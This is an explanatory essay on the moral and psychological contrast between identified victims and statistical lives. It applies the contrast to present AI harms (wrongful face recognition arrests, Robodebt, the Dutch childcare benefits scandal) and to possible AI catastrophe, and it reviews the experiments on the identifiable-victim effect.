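# Identified Victims and Statistical Lives in Comparing AI Harms

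## What is the difference between an identified victim and a statistical life?

Economists and moral philosophers use the term "identified victim" for a particular person known to have suffered a harm or to face a high risk of it. A "statistical life" is one expected to be lost in a group when nobody can say beforehand whose it will be. In debates about artificial intelligence, the identified victims are people whom automated systems have already wronged, such as a man whom police arrested because of a false face match. The statistical lives are those of the vast number of people who might die in an AI catastrophe (an event caused by AI that kills a large part of humanity or all of it). Money and attention given to one group are not available to the other, and people disagree about whether identified victims have a stronger moral claim or only attract more sympathy.

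### Schelling's girl and the Chilean miners

The contrast goes back to *The life you save may be your own* (Schelling, 1968), an essay by the economist Thomas Schelling on how governments should value saving lives. Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive "until Christmas", and predicted that strangers would flood the post office with small change for her. He expected that few people would cry or donate if they read instead that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals would decline and preventable deaths would rise by a "barely perceptible" amount.

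Schelling's example combines several features. The girl is a child, she has brown hair, and the public can help her with a gift, whereas the hospitals need a tax. The operation also extends her life by only a few months, which makes the imbalance worse, as Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) point out in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*. Most readers will recognise the pattern in the story, but the story doesn't show which feature is responsible for it.

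In one real case, the San José copper and gold mine in northern Chile caved in on 33 men on 5 August 2010. Rescuers brought all of them out alive after 69 days, at a cost that President Sebastián Piñera put at 10 to 20 million dollars. Epatko (2010) reported in *Chile's Mine Rescue* that private donations would cover a third of the cost, and the state copper company and the government would cover the rest.

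Within hours of the collapse, the men began climbing an emergency ladder in a ventilation shaft, but they got only a third of the way up because the owners had never finished the ladder. The shaft stayed clear for 48 hours, and the mining minister said the men could have got out if the ladder had been complete, according to The World (2016). DW's *Chile mine rescue* reports that accidents at the mine had killed eight people in the previous dozen years. After one of those deaths, in 2007, the regulator closed the mine, then let it reopen within the year on the owners' promise of a second escape route and better ventilation. They provided neither, and nobody came to inspect, according to the mining unions' account in IndustriALL's *Chile’s Rescue Illuminates Country’s Mine Safety Shortfalls* (2010).

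*Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) was the first book-length treatment of what it calls the "identified lives effect". People are more willing to help those identified as being at high risk of great harm than unidentified people who suffer, or will suffer, similar harm. Psychologists, who have run many experiments on this pattern, call it the identified-victim or identifiable-victim effect. The publisher's summary, as reproduced by the bookseller Akademika, presents the Chilean rescue as a puzzle because many safety measures that nobody had taken would have been more cost-effective.

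The rescue is weak evidence, though, of what any single decision-maker prefers. The owners who skimped on the ladder did not pay for the drilling, and probably no one had ever asked the donors to pay for a ladder. The Chilean state came closest to facing both choices. Its regulator had let this mine reopen and had 18 inspectors at the time of the collapse.

### Four differences in one phrase

Knowing people's names is not enough to make them identified victims. On the morning the San José mine collapsed, the company could have listed all of its roughly 140 employees. The collapse changed the level of danger, which became extreme for 33 of them. The contrast between identified victims and statistical lives usually mixes four separate things, and an argument that rests on one of them may not apply to the others.

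Sometimes a victim is statistical only because nobody knows who it is. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, takes from the philosopher Michael Otsuka the case of a dust cloud that will kill exactly one of forty million Californians, the one with a certain genetic predisposition. If the cloud comes, it is already settled who will die, but nobody knows who that is. In a companion case, a giant roulette wheel in the sky drops a ball on one Californian at random, and until the wheel stops there is no fact about who will die. Both deaths are statistical, but only in the first case is the victim merely unknown. Victims can also be unknown after the harm, as when a hospital discovers that it infected one in a hundred of last year's patients but doesn't know which ones.

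Risk can also be concentrated or spread. Pratt and Zeckhauser compare the girl's operation with a guardrail at a dangerous spot on a highway, which lowers the risk by one in a million for each of a million people who pass it and so saves one life on average. They use "identified lives" informally for small groups known to be at high risk, so the term depends on how concentrated the risk is rather than on whether the people are named. Stefánsson, in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, makes the same comparison with miners. The same money can rescue one trapped miner or pay for safety measures that cut the risk of death for each of 100 others by almost one percentage point. On average, either choice saves about one miner.

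Statistical lives also differ in how predictable the deaths are. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines a lottery that will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance that all eight million will be killed. Each New Yorker runs the same risk in both cases. The lottery is certain to kill 800 people, but nobody knows which ones. The second threat is an all-or-nothing risk, so everybody knows the victims would be the whole city, but not whether there will be any. Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton‐Barratt (2017), in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, call statistical lives "predictable" when the number of deaths can be forecast fairly accurately, and "unpredictable" when the deaths depend on an improbable event and most likely nobody will be affected. The lives at risk from a possible AI catastrophe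 are unpredictable in this sense.

A victim may also not exist yet. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, discusses efforts to help people who will live a thousand or even a hundred thousand years from now, whom no one can name. Being unborn does not by itself make a person's risk small. If buried waste is sure to poison the first household to build a house above it in 300 years, the members of that household face near-certain death, even though none of them has been born.

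### Claims, expected deaths and the price of a small risk

Philosophers mostly discuss these cases in terms of claims. A claim, which some authors call a "complaint", is an individual's moral reason for demanding help or protection. On Curran's definition, a person has a claim whenever some available option would leave her better or worse off, and the strength of the claim depends on how much difference the choice makes to her. Claims compete when no single choice can satisfy them all.

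Aggregation means adding up many people's claims to outweigh the claims of fewer people. Curran tests the idea with a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. A bystander can stop the train, but this will make every passenger somewhat late. If small claims always add up, then with enough passengers the bystander should let the train run over the man, which Curran takes to be plainly wrong no matter how many passengers there are. Yet it seems reasonable to save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one person from death, and this does involve adding up lesser claims to outweigh a greater one. Partial aggregation is an attempt to keep both judgements by adding up claims only if each is serious enough compared with the strongest competing claim.

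The expected number of deaths is the number of people exposed multiplied by each person's chance of dying. For both Francis's lottery and the all-or-nothing threat to New York, it is 8,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800. This figure is an average and may not be a possible outcome; the all-or-nothing threat will kill either eight million people or nobody. Steuwer describes forty million guns, each pointed at a different Californian and each with an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing. The expected number of deaths is one, but there is about a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 26% chance that at least two people die, and an 8% chance that at least three do.

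Curran applies the same calculation to a choice between present patients and AI risk. A philanthropist called Arthur can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI security research. The research would lower the risk of a fatal AI catastrophe in a country of 100 million people from one in a million to five in ten million. Cutting each person's risk by one in two million prevents 50 expected deaths across the population, forty more than the treatment. But the chance that the research saves anyone at all is also one in two million.

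Governments that compare safety measures put a price on the deaths prevented by using the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, gives the example of a city of one million where cleaner air lowers each resident's risk of premature death by one in 500,000, preventing two expected deaths. If each resident would pay 20 dollars for this (a price invented for illustration), the city would pay 20 million dollars in total, and the value of a statistical life would be 10 million dollars. Many analyses of pandemic policy used about this figure, according to The Regulatory Review's *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life*.

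Schelling introduced the term "statistical life" in the 1968 essay. It let economists avoid asking what a life is worth and study how people trade money against small risks to themselves. Banzhaf traces the need to put a value on statistical lives back to 1949, when the US Air Force had asked the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to plan a first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's model gave no weight to the lives of aircrews, which seemed impossible to quantify, and RAND recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, which infuriated the Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots.

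The resulting figure applies only to small risks. As Pratt and Zeckhauser observe, a person with a fatal disease may rationally spend nearly everything on a slim chance of a cure, because money is worth little to someone who will probably die anyway. Still, the figure gives a rough check on the Chilean case. The rescue cost 10 to 20 million dollars for 33 men, or about 300,000 to 600,000 dollars each. A Chilean value for 2010 would be below 10 million dollars, since poorer people can pay less for the same reduction in risk, but it would have to be far lower for the rescue to look extravagant. So the puzzle is why the ladder was left unfinished.

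### One death among a thousand people

Suppose a batch of medicine has gone out to 1,000 people, and one of them will die from it unless somebody pays for a recall, but nobody knows who. Nobody disputes that the expected number of deaths without a recall is one, but philosophers disagree about what claims the 1,000 people have.

On the ex ante ("beforehand") view, the strength of a person's claim depends on their chance of harm before anyone knows the outcome. Each of the 1,000 people has a one in 1,000 chance, so all 1,000 claims are weak. An official who declined to pay could truthfully tell each person that they had a 99.9% chance of avoiding harm.

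On the ex post ("afterwards") view, claims depend on the harms people will in fact suffer, whoever those people turn out to be. Someone on the list will die, and that person has one strong claim, as strong as it would be if the official knew their name.

Curran explains that the ex ante and ex post views disagree about how to pick people out. The ex ante view uses labels that refer to the same individual whatever happens, such as a legal name or a number from 1 to 1,000. The ex post view uses labels that refer to different people depending on the outcome, such as "the person who would die if not treated".

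The choice between the ex ante and ex post views matters when someone else needs the same money. Suppose it could instead pay for an operation on a named patient who will otherwise lose a leg. On the ex ante view, the patient has the strongest single claim, and the 1,000 can prevail only if their weak claims can be added together. On the ex post view, one person's claim to avoid death competes with the patient's claim to keep a leg.

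A person's "own chance" can be unclear. If a gene already settles whom the medicine will kill, the one-in-1,000 figure reflects the doctors' ignorance, and the carrier is certain to die without the recall. Steuwer, who defends a version of the ex ante view, counts the carrier's claim in full and discounts claims only when the victim is still to be determined by chance. The more traditional version uses the odds for people who can already be identified, so the carrier's claim is as weak as everyone else's.

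The ex post view has a problem when no death is certain. Suppose instead that the whole batch is either harmless or deadly to all 1,000 people, with a one in 1,000 chance that it is deadly. Ex ante, the case is the same, because each person still has the same small chance of dying and expected deaths are still one. Ex post, there may now be nobody who will die. Francis notes that many ex post views treat all the claims as small when there is only a small chance that anyone will be harmed. On those views, the 1,000 people again have 1,000 weak claims.

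## Which AI harms have named victims, and which do not?

The best-documented identified victims of AI are people American police arrested after a false face match. They have told their stories to reporters, and several have sued, so the details are in court papers. Governments have wrongly pursued far more people for welfare debts, and most of those people are known only to the officials who hold their files.

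### Arrests after a false face match

In 2018 a thief took several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the shop's security video to the Michigan State Police, whose face recognition search returned an expired driving-licence photo of Robert Williams. Detectives put the photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same video. A detective then applied for a warrant and left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how unreliable both steps were. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours in a dirty, overcrowded cell. This account comes from *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the case page of the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him.

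Williams sued in 2021. Three years later, Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, 2024). The city admitted no liability (ACLU, *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement*, 2024), but it agreed to change its police practices.

The new rules address a problem with lineups that follow a face recognition match. The software returns the faces in a database that look most like a picture, so a false match usually resembles the culprit. If detectives then place this lookalike in a lineup among strangers, a witness will tend to choose the lookalike. The choice seems to confirm the match but mostly repeats the same mistake. Yu and Wessler, both of the ACLU, count at least seven people whom police wrongly arrested after such lineups.

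Detroit detectives may no longer hold a lineup based only on a facial recognition match, and a match plus a lineup is not enough for an arrest warrant. They must record independent evidence and get two supervisors to sign off. Witnesses see one photo at a time, and nobody may tell them that the software produced a lead. A federal court can enforce these rules for four years, according to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024).

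The settlement paid 300,000 dollars to one identified victim. Its lineup rules protect people whom Detroit police would otherwise arrest by mistake in later years, and nobody can say who they are. The police must also audit every case since 2017 in which they used face recognition to get a warrant, and tell the prosecutor about any in which the only evidence was a match, with or without a lineup. The audit is a search for past victims whom nobody has connected with the software. They may not find out, because the summary leaves it to prosecutors to pass the information on.

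Such people existed when Williams's case became known. His was the first publicly reported arrest of its kind, but Yu and Wessler's list of April 2026 includes two earlier ones, of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Michael Oliver in Detroit, both in 2019. The AI Incident Database cites a Washington Post investigation that had found at least eight such arrests by January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gave a figure of at least nine as of March 2026. Yu and Wessler's list has fourteen names, and the ACLU knew of fifteen by June 2026. Two later additions to the April list, a North Carolina man and a Kentucky plaintiff, bring the total to at least sixteen.

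The count depends partly on how quickly cases come to light. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, in June 2021 on warrants from Maryland, a state she had never visited. Somebody on an email list for police and private investigators had run a bank's security image through face recognition and sent back her name. She spent six months in jail and lost her job, and the ACLU added her to its list only in 2026. The latest arrest on the ACLU's list is from August 2025, and a lag like hers would be enough to explain why it has none from 2026 yet.

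Angela Lipps, a fifty-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, was detained the longest among the 2025 cases. US Marshals arrested her in July on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, more than a thousand miles away. Clearview AI's software had linked her to a fraud there, according to The Jerusalem Post. Prosecutors dropped the charges just before Christmas, after she had spent more than five months in custody. Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that Fargo's police admitted "a few errors" and promised changes without apologising to her directly. New York City police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 although he was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. Police in Orlando arrested Beau Burgess that August.

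Several cases reached the courts in 2026. Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber, sued in June over his arrest on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. He had pledged the title to his truck to post bond. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) also mentions the North Carolina man, who spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges. Lipps is suing Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). In November a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit against a detective to proceed, and held that police may not arrest someone on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*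 (2026) describes the ruling, which decides only that the case can continue.

Being identified does not guarantee a victim redress, meaning correction and compensation for a wrong already done. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant and held her for ten hours. Her name and photograph appeared in news across the country. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2025, as Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025) reports.

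### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, wronged far more people. It automated the recovery of welfare payments. The government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period to get an assumed fortnightly income, and compared this with what the person had reported when claiming benefits. If the assumed income was higher, the person had to explain the difference or owe a debt.

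Suppose a woman earns 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the second half and truthfully reports no income. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights, so she seems to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight when she was claiming. This error was bound to be common. Professor Whiteford's analysis of the government's data, described in ANU Reporter, showed that almost nobody who received income had completely stable earnings while the scheme was running.

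Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully asserted debts of at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars against about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It recovered about 751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly 2,000 dollars each. Officials took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and tribunals repeatedly rejected it during the scheme. Justice Beach, who approved the latest settlement, noted many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt.

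The government has refunded or cancelled the debts. It also paid about 112 million dollars in compensation under a 2021 settlement. Documents from a later public inquiry suggested that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was, and two victims applied to reopen the settlement. In June 2026 the court approved another 475 million dollars. According to Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, about 125,000 people have registered for a share, fewer than a third of those the government had pursued.

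Most registrants can choose a fixed payment of 1,750 dollars if the government took money from them, or 1,000 dollars if it did not but they can show some other loss. Those with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. In October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* page listed October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected dates for fixed payments, and mid-2028 for the first individual ones. The people with the most serious claims will therefore wait until more than eight years after the scheme ended.

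Robodebt, which often appears in discussions of harm from AI, used a crude averaging formula and no machine learning. The AI researcher Anton van den Hengel told LSJ that the technology "was just computers". Pursuit's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* argues that the method was so simple that its harms were entirely predictable. Robodebt is still relevant to AI because a machine-learning system used in the same way could also apply one bad decision to hundreds of thousands of people before anyone stopped it.

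The government had the names of all 433,000 victims in its files, since officials had to know whom to pursue, but the public knows almost all of them only as a statistic. One of the few known by name is Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government chased twice for a debt of more than 14,000 dollars and after whom the court case is named.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal did involve machine learning, although it is hard to say how much of the damage came from it. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which paid parents an allowance towards childcare, used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Officials examined the claims with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that the official who checked a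 flagged claim received no explanation of the score.

The consequences depended on people and on the law. The authority interpreted the rules as requiring parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs to repay the whole year's allowance, even if the shortfall was small. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who had used the same childminding agency, without evidence against each of them. The authority refused repayment plans to parents it had labelled as fraudsters.

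In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents lost homes, jobs and marriages. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,000 children from affected families whom the authorities placed in care between 2015 and 2020, though the count does not show how many would have stayed at home without the debts. A parliamentary committee called the treatment of the parents an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

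The government promised at least 30,000 euros to each parent it recognised as a victim. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000, which implies payments of at least 1.2 billion euros. Many were still waiting for the government to assess their further losses. As in Australia, compensation depended on working out who had suffered what, which took years even though the state had all the names.

### Next year's victims

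A year before her arrest, Angela Lipps was one of millions of people whose pictures a face search might return by mistake. She was not yet an identified victim, and others are in that position now.

Suppose that police forces run a million face searches next year, and that one search in 10,000 leads them to treat the wrong person as a suspect. These figures are invented, but the calculation is the same with real ones:

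1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 misidentified people.

Nobody can name any of the hundred today. If the errors are independent, the actual number will very probably be between 80 and 120. If police arrest one in twenty of the people they misidentify, they will make about five wrongful arrests, and the chance of none is less than 1%. These victims are predictable, and they are statistical in the same way as Schelling's hospital patients, except that most of them will lose their liberty or reputation rather than their lives.

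Each person's risk of wrongful arrest is small, but some groups face a higher risk than others. The ACLU and Yu and Wessler point out that tests have repeatedly found higher rates of false matches for people of colour, women, and the young and old. Most of the known wrongful arrests were of Black people. Officials can therefore say which groups are most at risk, but not which people in them police will wrongly arrest.

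Some past victims are also unknown. The ACLU argued in *The Untold Number of People Implicated in Crimes They Didn't Commit* that the Williams case was unusual because people had heard of it. Lawyers for Jason Killinger, whom police in Reno, Nevada, arrested in 2023, allege that the force has systematically misused face recognition. The officer who arrested him has testified that the arrest should never have happened, according to Biometric Update. The wider allegation is unproven, but if it is true, there are people in Reno with claims to redress whom nobody has contacted.

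Robodebt shows that the victims of a faulty system need not be random. Once the government had chosen its formula, the tax and benefit records largely determined whom it would wrong, since anyone with irregular earnings was likely to get a false debt. This resembles Otsuka's dust cloud, which kills only the person with a certain gene. Officials could have run the formula on old records and listed most of the victims before sending a letter. This isn't possible with face searches, because the victim depends on crimes not yet committed and images not yet taken.

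Errors in a scheme like this one are also not independent. Before the launch, a minister who was unsure whether averaging was reliable faced two likely results. Either the formula would work and wrong few people, or it would fail and wrong hundreds of thousands. This is somewhat like an all-or-nothing risk, although the harm is an ordinary one that officials are causing today.

Spending on present harms often helps statistical victims. A city can respond to harm from face recognition by paying for better lineup procedures or by compensating Robert Williams, but only the compensation helps someone the city can name. Many people who want more attention for present harms want both responses.

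### Everyone alive can be named

A possible AI catastrophe threatens everyone now alive, including Robert Williams, Angela Lipps and Katherine Prygodicz. Governments already have most people's names on file.

If a catastrophe would kill everybody, the only uncertainty is whether it will happen, as with Francis's all-or-nothing threat to New York. Under Lipsitch and colleagues' classification, the lives at risk are still statistical, of the unpredictable kind. But by the usual definition they are not statistical, because we know whose lives they are.

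A catastrophe that killed only part of humanity would combine uncertainty about whether anyone will die with uncertainty about who will. Suppose, using an invented figure, that there is a one in 1,000 chance of an event that would kill half of eight billion people at random. Each person's chance of dying is one in 2,000, and the expected number of deaths is four million. There is a 99.9% chance that nobody dies and a 0.1% chance that four billion people do. The people at risk are identifiable, but nobody could say in advance which half would die.

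Any list of names would also go out of date. If a catastrophe came in twenty years, a list made today would include many people who had died of other causes by then and leave out everyone under twenty. A later catastrophe would have a larger share of victims who are not yet born today.

The San José miners' names were on a list before the roof fell, but that did not make them identified victims. Similarly, having a name is not enough to make someone alive today an identified victim of a possible AI catastrophe. That depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and estimates differ enormously. If each person's chance of dying in one were one in a million, people alive today would resemble drivers on a road without a guardrail. If it were one in ten, the risk would be high enough that everyone alive could reasonably be called an identified victim.

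A rescue can save just the trapped miners, but nobody can pay to protect Angela Lipps alone from an AI catastrophe, since whatever lowers the risk for her lowers it for everyone. A donor can, however, pay her legal bills without helping anyone else. People may therefore see her as a victim of a false arrest but not as someone at risk from a catastrophe, although she is both.

The table applies the four differences to each of these harms.

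| Harm | Can anyone say who the victims are? | Concentrated or spread? | Can anyone forecast the number? | Are the victims alive now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known wrongful arrests | Yes, by name | Concentrated; already happened | Already counted: at least 16 in the US | Yes |
| Undiscovered wrongful arrests | No | Concentrated; already happened | Fixed, but nobody knows it | Nearly all |
| Next year's false matches | No | Spread unevenly over people in the databases | Yes, if someone measures the error rate | Nearly all |
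| Robodebt and Dutch benefit debts | Yes, in government files | Concentrated; already happened | Already counted: about 433,000 and over 40,000 | Most; some have died |
| AI catastrophe soon | Yes, if it kills everyone | Spread over everyone | No: nobody or billions | Nearly all |
| AI catastrophe in a later century | No | Spread over everyone then alive | No: nobody or billions | No |

The distinction between present and catastrophic AI harms is different from the one between identified and statistical victims. False matches are a present harm, but nobody can name the people who will be falsely matched next year, and an extinction in the near future would kill people who already have names.

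## Do people really do more for a named victim?

Schelling never tested his prediction that strangers would do more for the brown-haired girl than for hospital patients they could not name. Psychologists began testing it almost thirty years later, and several early experiments supported it. Much larger experiments have since found a tiny effect or none.

### Separating the possible causes

*Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) begins with the case of Jessica McClure, a toddler who spent 58 hours trapped in a Texas well in 1987. Americans gave her family more than $700,000 in the months after her rescue, when the money could no longer help get her out. Jessica differed from a statistical victim in four ways that might explain the gifts. People knew a lot about her, and she was certain to die without help. She was the only person in danger, so saving her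 meant saving everyone at risk, and the accident had already happened.

Jenni and Loewenstein wrote pairs of short scenarios that differed in just one of these respects and asked 127 students and shoppers how important it was to act in each. They then put revised scenarios to 121 visitors at Pittsburgh's airport.

In the airport study, adding a victim's job, family and photograph to a news story did not increase people's support for helping the victim. The story was about someone trapped in a collapsed garage after an earthquake, and people said how strongly they would support closing a nearby freeway whose vibrations might bring down more rubble. People also gave no more priority to someone who had already been exposed to a poison than to someone about to be exposed. In the first study, they gave higher ratings to preventing certain deaths than probable ones, but this difference disappeared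 when they saw the two scenarios side by side, and it did not appear in the second study.

Only the share of victims saved seemed to matter. One road programme would prevent all 25 yearly deaths at one interchange, and another would prevent 25 of the 50,000 yearly road deaths in the United States. About half the participants thought the interchange programme was more important, even when they compared the two directly, and few preferred the other. Jenni and Loewenstein suggested that "percentage of reference group saved effect" might be a more accurate name for the phenomenon.

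They took this as a sign that people care more about concentrated risk. But the 25 people in the first programme are those who die at the interchange, and each person who drives through it may face only a tiny risk. The airport study shows the problem more clearly. Its scenario described two pedestrians who die every year at a Pittsburgh intersection as two of four deaths there, two of 112 in the region or two of 1,700 in the state. People gave the safety project higher priority when the total was smaller, even though the pedestrians' risk was the same in all three versions. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

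### A victim nobody describes

Any description of a victim, even a first name, gives people something they may like or dislike. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) therefore told givers nothing about the victim except that the person had already been chosen.

In one experiment, students at Carnegie Mellon University each received ten dollars in tokens, and half of them then drew a card that took the money away. Each student who kept the money could give some of it to one who had lost it. Some givers drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Nobody learned whose number it was. The 76 students gave an average of $3.42 when they had already drawn the number and $2.12 when they had not. The share who gave nothing was similar in both groups, but 46% of those who drew the number first gave at least half, compared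 with 19% of those who drew it afterwards.

Small and Loewenstein then approached 234 people at Pittsburgh's airport and shopping centres who had just earned five dollars for filling in a survey. A letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses with poor families, described four families on its waiting list. Half the letters said the charity had already chosen which family would get the next house, without saying which, and half said it would choose later. People gave $2.93 on average if the charity had chosen and $2.33 if it had not.

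These two experiments come closest to isolating the effect of identification, but the evidence is modest. If the timing made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in fifty in the first experiment and one in twenty in the second. The first experiment also assigned whole sessions of ten students to one version, so something unusual about a session could have affected many gifts at once.

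### One child, eight children and a famine

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked whether people do more for identified victims when there are several of them. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight, who would die unless donors raised 1.5 million shekels (about 300,000 dollars) for a drug. The sum was the same in both cases. Some students learned nothing else about the children, some learned their ages, some learned their ages and names, and some learned their ages and names and saw their photographs.

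Students said they would give an average of 84 shekels for a single child whose age, name and photograph they were shown, compared with 47 for a child without any details. For a group of eight children, they said they would give 43 with all the details, or about five per child, and 44 without. The average for a single child with a name and age but no photograph was 73, but answers varied so much that this did not differ reliably from the other results.

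A second experiment with 112 students found the same pattern, and the single identified child also caused the most distress. In a third, 78 students could donate real money, including the ten shekels they had just earned. They gave 6.4 shekels to one identified child and 3.2 to a group of eight. All the children in this experiment were identified, so it did not test the effect of identification with real money.

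If Kogut and Ritov are right, publishing the names of all 433,000 Robodebt victims would do little to increase sympathy for them, but a photograph of one of them, Katherine Prygodicz, might do more.

In the best-known experiment, from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006), 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus received five dollars for a survey and then a letter from the charity Save the Children. Some letters had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and others had statistics about hunger in four African countries. People who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17.

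Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. They gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 in response to the statistics. The gap shrank almost entirely because gifts to Rokia fell. In another experiment, with 159 people, Rokia received $2.38 when she appeared alone and $1.43 when the letter also included the famine statistics. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought weakens sympathy for a particular victim without creating sympathy for victims described by statistics.

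They also found that people who had just done arithmetic gave less to Rokia than people who had just written down their feelings about words such as "baby". Which exercise people did made no difference to how much they gave to famine relief.

Rokia's letter differed from the statistics in much more than identifying a victim. It described one child, showed her face, and presented a need that a few dollars could plausibly do more to meet than the need described in the statistics. Any of these differences could explain the large gap in donations.

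### Larger samples, smaller effects

A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, as *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) reports. A correlation of this size means that people helped an identified victim more by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary. Donations in the first Rokia experiment had a standard deviation of about two dollars, so the effect would be about 20 cents.

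Lee and Feeley found a larger effect when the victim was a single child in a photograph, when the cause was poverty rather than illness or injury, and when the victim did not seem responsible for their situation. Most people known to have been harmed by AI meet only some of these conditions. Robert Williams, for example, was an adult whom police suspected of theft, and people who heard about him before his innocence was clear might have blamed him for the arrest.

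Even 0.05 may be too high. The three largest studies in the collection found effects close to zero, and the one with 12,802 participants found a correlation of 0.004. Researchers publish positive results more readily than null ones, which inflates the average of published studies. Maier, Wong and Feldman re-analysed the collection with a method that corrects for this and estimated a correlation of 0.002, or less than a cent in the Rokia experiment. In their analysis, the data were about fifteen times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

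Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) also repeated the Rokia research in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*. They published their plan in advance so that they could not adjust the analysis to suit the results. Identification explained about 6% of the variation in donations in the original experiment but 0.0% in theirs, with a margin of error that ran only up to 0.3%. FORRT's public register of replications lists this one attempt in its entry for the original study, *Sympathy and callousness*, and records it as failed.

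Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment with 1,835 Americans instead of 112 Israeli students, again with a published plan. Identifying the children made no difference to donations, whether there was one child or eight. It also didn't affect how much distress or sympathy people reported.

The donation questions could have hidden a difference, because the money was hypothetical and capped at five dollars, and many people chose the maximum. But the same questions did detect that participants who read that the children were Russian offered less than those who knew nothing about the children. Identification can therefore reduce help when it reveals that the victim is a foreigner.

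Most of these experiments also hold constant the number of people a gift can save, so they leave out the harder choice, in which helping the identified victim means saving fewer people. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) included that choice in two experiments, one about children with cancer and one about COVID-19, with almost 2,000 participants in total. Participants could support a project that would treat one identified patient or one that would treat three unidentified patients, and they did not prefer the project for the identified patient.

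In a separate experiment, Erlandsson compared a project that would treat four patients now with one that would treat six patients a year later. This time people did prefer the project that treated fewer patients. So a donor who puts today's wrongful arrests ahead of a future catastrophe may be responding to when the harm happens rather than to whether the victims are named.

Some newer evidence still favours individual stories. In *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026) showed people videos about a humanitarian crisis and let them donate. Stories and photographs of individuals drew the highest donations, data charts drew less, and a mixture of stories and charts drew the least. Small and colleagues saw a similar result when they put famine statistics beside Rokia's story. However, the videos differed in their whole style, so this experiment is only weak evidence about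 the effect of identification alone.

A null result in a five-dollar appeal does not prove that people would treat trapped miners like any other group, because none of these experiments reproduced weeks of news coverage or a rescue in which everybody can see who will die if it stops. The results do weaken the common claim that concern about present AI harms comes from the identified-victim effect, since large samples barely detect that effect.

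### Stories about the reader's own future

An AI catastrophe would threaten the person a campaigner is trying to persuade, so a story about one could make the reader the victim. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that does this for other risks. Participants answer questions about their lives, and a language model writes the start of a story in which an event affects them. They then continue the story, accepting or rejecting the model's suggestions as they type.

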